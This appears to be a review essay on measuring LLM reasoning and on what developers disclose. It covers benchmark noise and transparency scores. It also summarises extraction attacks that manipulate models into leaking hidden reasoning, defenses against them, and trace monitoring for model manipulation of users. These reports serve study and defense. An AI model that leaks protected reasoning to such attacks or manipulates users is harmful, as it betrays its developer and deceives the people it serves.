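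An example's score also depends on when it appears in training. *f-INE* (2025) found that the same example scored high when it appeared early and much lower when it appeared later. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) analyzes a further problem in reinforcement learning. Removing an early example can change the responses the model generates later, and therefore the data it learns from. A calculation that treats the later data as fixed misses this effect.

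Influence functions are still useful for choosing which data to test by retraining. *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (Humane, Cudrano and colleagues, 2025) used them to prune fine-tuning examples. Within a model family, this gave better results on mathematics than selecting examples by perplexity or similarity.

### Counting checks and second thoughts

Ruis and colleagues had another language model classify how each influential document related to the question. The model labeled almost every document "reasoning traces", so they discarded that label. Studies that count reasoning habits depend on similar labels or on lists of words.

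The lists of expressions used to identify reflection vary considerably. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) uses terms such as "wait", "recheck" and "reconsider", and "wait" made up about 97 percent of the matches in DeepSeek-R1's output. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) also counts "but", "however" and "oh". *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) counts a whole response as reflective if it contains one listed expression, so longer responses are more likely to be counted.

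In the pencil problem, a keyword search would count "Wait, the teacher may need erasers too" as reflection even though it checks nothing. It would miss "12 × 12 = 144, which is less than 150", which is a real check. A language model acting as judge may miss this check too. The prompt in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) accepts only steps that explicitly refer to the model's own reasoning, so it would probably exclude this one.

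Different definitions of reflection can produce opposite findings. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* found more reflection words on harder problems. Kang and colleagues counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection and found more of it on easier problems. Both results can be correct, since traces on hard problems tend to be longer and to reach a first answer later.

Kang and colleagues also examined the effect of reflection in 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models. More than 90 percent of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Text after the first answer made up 17 to 48 percent of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. In a study of moral dilemmas, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) classified 94.8 percent of QwQ-32B's traces with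 verification as shallow reconsideration and 1.2 percent as self-correction.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) tests whether a sentence in a reasoning trace affects the answer by generating the rest of the trace many times from the start of each sentence. If "13" becomes a much more common answer once the trace includes "Wait, 12 packs hold only 144", that sentence probably affected the result. This test is more direct than looking for the word "wait", which a model can write without checking anything, or for a changed answer, since a careful check of a correct answer would leave it unchanged.

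#### When agreement is misleading

Researchers often validate automatic labels by comparing them with human ones, but the percentage of matching labels can be high for a trivial reason. Suppose two annotators each mark 3 of 100 steps as checks and agree on only one of those steps. They still agree on 96 steps, because they both left 95 unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

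$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.96 - 0.942}{1 - 0.942} \approx 0.31$$

A kappa of 1 means annotators agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports 97 percent agreement among three annotators on whether a reasoning step was present, but a version of kappa for several annotators was only 0.14. The paper attributes the low value to the uneven mix of labels. But with so few examples of one label, the test provides little evidence about whether annotators can recognize it.

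Simple judgments tend to be more reliable than detailed ones. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) asked whether a trace mainly tried to solve a problem or concluded that it was unsolvable. Agreement (kappa) was 0.94 between the language model and each of two people, and 0.96 between the people. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), kappa was 0.71 for whether a trace backtracked at all, but agreement on the number of backtracks was low. *BiasTrace* (2026) dropped two of its labels because kappa was consistently below 0.3.

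A good kappa doesn't guarantee that a trend is right. Kou and colleagues compared two language-model judges with expert labels on 60 sentences from Olmo 3, taken before and after reinforcement learning:

| Labels | Kappa with experts | Revisions before, % | Revisions after, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 1.3 | 15.9 |
| First judge | 0.64 | 26.0 | 12.9 |
| Second judge | 0.71 | 1.5 | 12.9 |

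The first judge reversed the trend because it greatly overcounted revisions in the base model's text. Researchers therefore need to check a judge separately on each model they compare. A small sample of sixty sentences was enough to reveal this problem.

### How noise can look like an improvement

Accuracy is easier to define than reflection, but small tests measure it imprecisely. If a model has a 50 percent chance of solving each of 30 independent problems, the standard error of its score on one run is

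$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091$$

or about 9 percentage points. A true accuracy of 50 percent could easily produce a score of 40 or 60.

Repeating the test removes only part of this error. Suppose a model always solves 10 of a test's 30 problems, never solves another 10, and solves the remaining 10 half the time. Its scores on repeated runs will have a standard deviation of about 5.3 points, and averaging ten runs reduces this to 1.7. The choice of problems adds a separate error with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, if the pool they were drawn from has the same mix. Only a larger test can reduce that error, though some of it cancels when two models take the same test.

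*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the tokens a model samples. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points, most on the two smallest tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same test on different computing clusters moved them by up to 8.

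Two groups retested models that developers had made by applying reinforcement learning to a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Tu and colleagues averaged 32 runs, and Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten. The table gives the models' accuracy on AIME 2024.

| Model | Reported by developers, % | Tu and colleagues, % | Hochlehnert and colleagues, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 30.9 | 29.7 |
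| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 31.5 | 34.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 38.5 | 37.0 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the starting model at 28.7 percent. Open-RS3 scored only 1.0 point higher, while DeepScaleR scored 8.3 points higher. The spread between runs implies a standard error of about 2.6 points for DeepScaleR's gain, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain it.

Retesting can raise a score as well as lower it. In a test by Tu and colleagues, one Nemotron model scored 6.4 points higher on AMC 2023 than its developers had reported. Tu and colleagues caution that some gaps between reported and retested scores reflect different metrics and settings, so the gaps do not measure exaggeration alone.

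### Weak baselines and unequal budgets

Even a precise score can give a misleading gain if the starting model was tested under poor conditions. Kou and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 16.9 percent on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning and 76.0 percent afterward, a gain of 59 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues, who tuned the settings for each model, measured the same base model at 64.3 percent. Against that baseline, the gain would be about 12 points. This difference does not affect the conclusion Kou and colleagues reached, because they were studying the word "wait", but it would affect a claim about improved reasoning.

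The best prompt differs between models, so giving every model the same one can put some at a disadvantage. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models did worse without their usual chat template, but Qwen's mathematical base models did not.

A fair comparison also requires the same number of attempts per problem for each model. On a problem that a model solves in 20 percent of attempts, comparing pass@8 after training with pass@1 before it would show a gain of 63 points even if training had changed nothing. Token limits can also distort the comparison, because a response that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong. Training that only shortens responses can therefore appear to improve reasoning.

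Another useful baseline is a model trained by a different method. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning usually beats reinforcement learning on the same base model, but their results are mixed. Oat-Zero-7B, trained with reinforcement learning, scored higher than Qwen's instruction-tuned version on AIME 2024 (28.0 percent to 15.7 percent) but lower on MATH-500 (79.4 percent to 82.9 percent).

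In one comparison of released models, those fine-tuned on reasoning traces generalized better than those trained with reinforcement learning. But many of the fine-tuned models had learned from the traces of much larger models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of a stronger teacher.

### What an adequate experiment would report

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten test runs on small benchmarks, with settings tuned for each model, and publication of the code, prompts and outputs. Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for RLVR that also covers unanswered questions, confidence and contamination. Taken together with the problems in study design and behavior counts, these recommendations suggest that a report should include:

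- Every difference between the training runs, including the numbers of problems, tokens and updates.
- The average and spread of results over several training runs of each version, and over repeated tests of each resulting model.
- Accuracy at several numbers of attempts, with equal budgets for all models and the share of responses that reached the token limit.
- The share of questions each model left unanswered, its accuracy on questions that both models attempted, and how well its confidence matched its accuracy.
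- A contamination check and results on at least one test that shows no sign of contamination.
- The exact definition of any behavior the researchers counted, and agreement with human labels for each model separately.

Repeating the training runs is the most expensive part of measuring an effect, but repeated tests can't replace it. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that each checkpoint series they studied came from a single run, so their error ranges cover only variation in testing. Suppose that retraining on the same data changes a model's true accuracy with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one run of each version, the difference between them has a standard error of 4.2 points, however many times researchers test the models. With five runs of each, the standard error falls to 1.9 points. A 4-point gain would be unremarkable with one run of each version but reasonably good evidence of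 an effect with five.

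## What developers disclose and why they withhold the rest

Outside researchers need all of a model's training ingredients to retrain it with one changed. Developers of the most widely used models publish few of these ingredients, so outsiders explain those models' reasoning mostly by analogy with smaller, more open models.

### What an outsider would need

Suppose a model answers 12 packs in the pencil problem, then writes "Wait" and corrects itself. An outsider trying to explain this would start with the data mixture and example traces, to see how often the training text used "Wait" and what usually followed. They would also check whether the annotators' instructions favored visible checking and whether the reward code scored length or format. They would need the filtering rules, because discarding traces with no self-correction can create the habit unintentionally. Checkpoints from several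 stages would show when the habit appeared.

A written description can't fully replace the code. For example, a developer who published only the standard formula for PPO would leave out, perhaps unknowingly, the division by response length that Liu and colleagues found in the code.

Closed developers offer their models only through their own services. Open-weight developers release the final parameters, so anyone can run the model. Fully open projects also release the data and code. The table compares the usual practice of the first two groups with that of Olmo 3.

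| Material | Leading closed developers | Open-weight developers | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data mixture | Broad types of source | Broad types, sometimes with rough amounts | Full data sets |
| Example traces | Summaries of new traces | New traces from the released model, but seldom the training traces | Both |
| Annotator instructions | Seldom | Seldom | Think's preference pairs followed a published rule, without annotators |
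| Reward code | No | Sometimes a formula, seldom the code | Yes |
| Filters | General description | Partial description | Yes |
| Checkpoints | No | Final weights, sometimes the base model | Several from each main stage |

DeepSeek described R1's rewards in detail but withheld the training code and most of the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. Open post-training data is especially rare. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, whose author helped build Olmo, Nvidia's Nemotron models are among the few that include it.

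Even these records don't show how the models that supplied training data were themselves trained. Interconnects notes that Nemotron learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, and Olmo from a mix of open and closed ones. Anyone can read the traces that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B generated for Olmo 3, but the Allen Institute can't publish the data and rewards that shaped how those two models write them.

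### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of company practices. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13 on 100 indicators covering how each company built its flagship model, the model itself, and the model's use after release. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, from public information, and used an AI agent to look for documents they had missed.

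The index was published in December 2025, and no newer edition had appeared by early December 2026. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models the index covers, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The scores therefore reflect what companies disclosed about models they have since replaced.

The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36.

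Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the 2025 edition added indicators and made several existing ones harder to meet. It also scored four companies for the first time, at 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

Some companies disclosed less than before. Meta's transparency score dropped from 60 to 31, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 percent to 30 percent.

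Training data was among the most opaque subjects, as in both earlier editions. Only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to replicate its data, and only IBM let external parties such as auditors see it. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. Without that information, outsiders must look for contamination indirectly, as Wu and colleagues did when they prompted Qwen to complete partial test problems.

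Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, a category that covers whether it derives from another model, such as a teacher used for distillation. DeepSeek and Alibaba released their models' weights but scored only 32 and 26, so releasing weights did not guarantee openness about anything else.

A model's total score doesn't reliably show how well outsiders could explain its reasoning. Only a few indicators are directly relevant, such as those for the instructions given to data workers, the learning objective of each stage, the training code, and users' access to the tokens a model writes before its answer. None is specifically about reward functions or intermediate checkpoints. DeepSeek has a low total even though its public account of how it trained a reasoning model is one of the most detailed from any company.

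### Reasons that developers give

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing or training.

Developers withhold different materials for different reasons. Detailed traces about breaking into a computer network could directly help an attacker. The weight on a length penalty, or an instruction telling annotators to prefer concise answers, would mostly help a rival company.

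Developers also connect copying with misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that someone who replicates a model's capabilities may not replicate its safety measures, and calls reasoning traces a prime target for such copying. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These companies would lose business to a cheap copy even if it were safe, so it is hard to tell how much the safety concern affects what they withhold.

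OpenAI is open about its commercial concerns. In a 2026 memo quoted in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, the company accepts that distillation has legitimate uses but forbids using its models' outputs "to create imitation frontier AI models that replicate our capabilities".

OpenAI gave a different kind of reason in September 2024, when it released its first reasoning model, o1, and showed users a model-written summary instead of the trace. It wanted to be able to monitor the trace for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. It argued that the model therefore had to be free to write its reasoning in unaltered form, so OpenAI could not train the trace to comply with its policies or to please users. It also did not want to show users an unaligned trace directly. The company cited user experience and competitive advantage as other considerations,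 and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

The monitoring argument mainly supports keeping the trace out of the reward, which a developer could do while still showing the trace to users. But a visible trace is part of the product, so a developer will be tempted to clean it up, as DeepSeek did with R1's. Hiding the trace removes much of that temptation, but it also leaves the public with only the company's assurance that it has not trained on the trace.

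### Distillation and protected traces

OpenAI's recent explanations focus on distillation. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 30, 2026) describes an operation that had been extracting what the company calls protected reasoning, the model's internal record of working through a task. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing this reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or accessing stored conversations. Maldonado's *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* recounts Anthropic's earlier report, from February, that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had 16 million interactions with Claude.

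OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* followed on November 20 and presents copying as a safety issue, particularly for cybersecurity. O’Shei (2026) summarizes the central experiment in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, using either a teacher's exact traces or high-level summaries. After supervised fine-tuning and light reinforcement learning, the students trained on exact traces performed better.

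Most of the student models that Bhambri and colleagues trained also learned more from full traces than from summaries. A summary can preserve the teacher's method but leave out where the teacher checked a result or changed course. Fine-tuning on such a summary gives the student no examples of either.

OpenAI has added several defenses against attempts to extract a model's reasoning. Classifiers check whether the text a model sends to outside tools contains leaked reasoning. If a user edits an earlier message, the system removes the reasoning that came after it, so the user can't reframe the conversation and ask the model to explain that reasoning. In OpenAI's internal test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra.

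An attacker would need about 18,500 attempts to collect 10,000 traces at the first rate and 5 million at the second. The campaign against Claude involved 16 million interactions. If OpenAI did not block the accounts first, that many attempts would yield about 32,000 traces even at the second rate, several times as many as Li and colleagues needed to transform their student model. The estimate also assumes that real attackers would do no better than those in OpenAI's test.

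#### Whether hiding the traces works

An attacker may not need the exact traces. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, object that researchers usually test a defense right after distillation, even though an attacker could keep training. When they continued with reinforcement learning, some defenses that had seemed effective failed. Simple attacks using data easily obtained from current commercial services improved reasoning as much as more sophisticated attacks that extracted the full hidden traces. They conclude that a defense probably won't work if it leaks enough information to reconstruct approximate traces.

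This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding, since both experiments included reinforcement learning. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's students had only a light round of it. A longer round might have closed the gap, much as reinforcement learning made up for flawed examples in the Countdown experiments. The training materials may also have differed, since a reconstructed trace can restore steps that a high-level summary omits. Under either explanation, hiding exact traces makes a model harder to copy, but a well-equipped competitor could still do it.

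Other researchers have tried to make visible traces less useful to copiers. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) change the probabilities from which a model samples its next token, so that its traces become much less effective as training data while the model remains useful. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026) consider whether a copier could detect such changes, since a copier who recognizes altered traces can easily discard them.

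Altered traces would let users see some of a model's reasoning but would make it harder to study. A strange phrase might come from the training data, the reward or the developer's protective changes to the trace. If those changes are hard to detect, researchers could mistake their effects for patterns the model had learned.

Distillation is also ordinary practice in the industry. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models and that OpenAI offers distillation tools to business customers. Interconnects says xAI has distilled OpenAI's models, and calls distilling closed models a long-standing gray area. OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless urged the US government to treat copying by Chinese companies as a national security threat, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). In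 the same article, OpenAI president Greg Brockman says technology can also help solve the problem.

### What users and researchers lose

O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need to see them to follow what an agent is doing. A trace isn't always reliable, but it often contains the first sign that an automated process has gone wrong. If an agent misreads an instruction and plans to delete the wrong files, someone reading the trace can stop it before it acts, while someone who sees only a brief summary may not find out until afterward.

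The developer can still run its own monitor on the hidden trace, but it doesn't always know what a particular customer wanted. An instruction to delete old records could be routine at one company and a serious mistake at another.

For researchers, a summary adds a second possible source of omissions. Suppose a model's traces mention a hint in 40 percent of the cases where the hint determined the answer, and the summarizer keeps 70 percent of those mentions. Researchers who see only the summaries will find the hint in 28 percent of those cases. They can't tell whether the model or the summarizer left out the rest, so they can't measure how faithful the traces are.

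Outsiders can still study open-weight models, whose full traces anyone can generate. This helps explain why so much of the public evidence about reasoning comes from Qwen, Llama, Olmo and DeepSeek-R1. Closed developers could give vetted researchers the exact traces under conditions that prevent training on the text. This would protect against copying while hindering research less than withholding the traces does.

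### Reasons that outsiders infer

Orr (2026) writes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that copyright suits give companies a motive to say little about their data. A detailed list of sources could show a publisher that it has grounds to sue. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Fear of such suits could explain secrecy about books and web pages, but not about the weights in a reward formula or the instructions for judging a trace.

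Privacy is a stronger reason for withholding individual examples. Developers train on some of their users' conversations, and publishing these could expose personal details even with the names removed. Traces can also contain private information or a business's confidential instructions to the model. Developers could still publish the proportions of their data mixtures, their filtering rules, and synthetic problems that contain no user data.

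Contracts may also legally restrict what developers disclose. Developers license text from news publishers and online platforms, and a supplier may forbid a developer to release its data or even to name the supplier. Wan and colleagues report that outsiders know little about the terms of these licenses, including the total cost and what individual creators receive. Most of the contracts are secret, so outsiders cannot check how often they restrict disclosure. Annotation companies may impose similar conditions because their methods for recruiting and instructing experts are part of what they sell.

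A developer may also be unable to reconstruct exactly what it did. Orr describes the making of data sets as iterative and ad hoc, and argues that documentation later makes the process look clean and linear. A team might try several filters, keep the one that gave the best benchmark score, and record only the final setting. The published account would then be accurate but would not explain why the team rejected the alternatives. Missing records could explain gaps in a report, but not why a company withholds code and data it still has.

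IBM's score shows that these obstacles don't rule out detailed disclosure. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's transparency mostly reflects how much the company prioritizes it. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as high as the rest on disclosing how they built their models, perhaps because corporate customers ask for such information. IBM may also have less to lose, since competitors have less reason to copy its Granite models than the strongest models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Its example is therefore weaker evidence that every company could disclose as much with equally little risk.

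### What disclosure laws require

California's AB 2013, the Training Data Transparency Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data in twelve categories. As Orr explains, these include the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned it, and whether it contains copyrighted, private or synthetic material.

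The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, and the European Commission began enforcing its rules for these models in August 2026. The Commission's template for the summary covers public and licensed data sets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. Large developers have to list the top 10 percent of web domains by the amount of content scraped from them.

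Early disclosures under California's law have been vague. OpenAI's statement lists publicly available internet sources, licensed data sets, synthetic data, human-labeled data, and user data. Orr points out that a copyright holder can't tell from it whether OpenAI used a particular work. xAI challenged the law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. A federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

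More detailed lists of data sources would help copyright holders and might expose some contamination. They would do less to explain a model's reasoning, because a developer can train very different habits from the same sources. For example, Shao and colleagues compared five rewards on one Qwen model, and a summary of data sources could have been identical for all five.

The same problem arises with annotation, because "human-labeled data" is accurate whether the annotators had two minutes or an hour per response, and whether their instructions favored short answers or visible checking. A list of websites also would not show that a developer had repeated the best pages and dropped the worst, as Olmo 3's developers did.

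Orr makes a related criticism of the laws, that knowing what a data set contains gives little insight into why the developer chose that material. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, for example, run their own web crawlers but have not disclosed how these programs find and prioritize pages. Earlier research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favor older, well-linked English-language sites.

A disclosure law meant to help explain model behavior would have to cover rewards, annotator guidelines and filters as well as data sources. Developers would have a stronger claim to trade secrecy over the first three, since a competitor could copy a reward formula much more easily than it could license the same books. Regulators could limit the commercial damage by having developers disclose the details to an auditor, who would publish only conclusions.

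### Limits on outside evaluators

Some companies have begun to give outside evaluators this kind of access voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 13, 2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

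The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Another person told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

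How a company trains its model's reasoning traces probably falls into this overlap. An evaluator deciding whether a monitor can rely on a model's trace needs to know whether training rewarded or penalized the trace's content. But a company could remove that information from the public report as a trade secret, because it is also a detail of the training method. Readers would then see the evaluator's conclusion without one of the main facts behind it.

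Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, summarizes replies from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic said evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, findings and publications, but it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it does not want to approve whole reports, but it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators say when it has made large cuts.

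The sources said both companies had wanted strict control until at least October 5, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by October 8. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto. METR is assessing risk, so its reports could confirm or dispute Anthropic's claims about Claude's reasoning. However, outside researchers would still need the data and code to test those claims by retraining.
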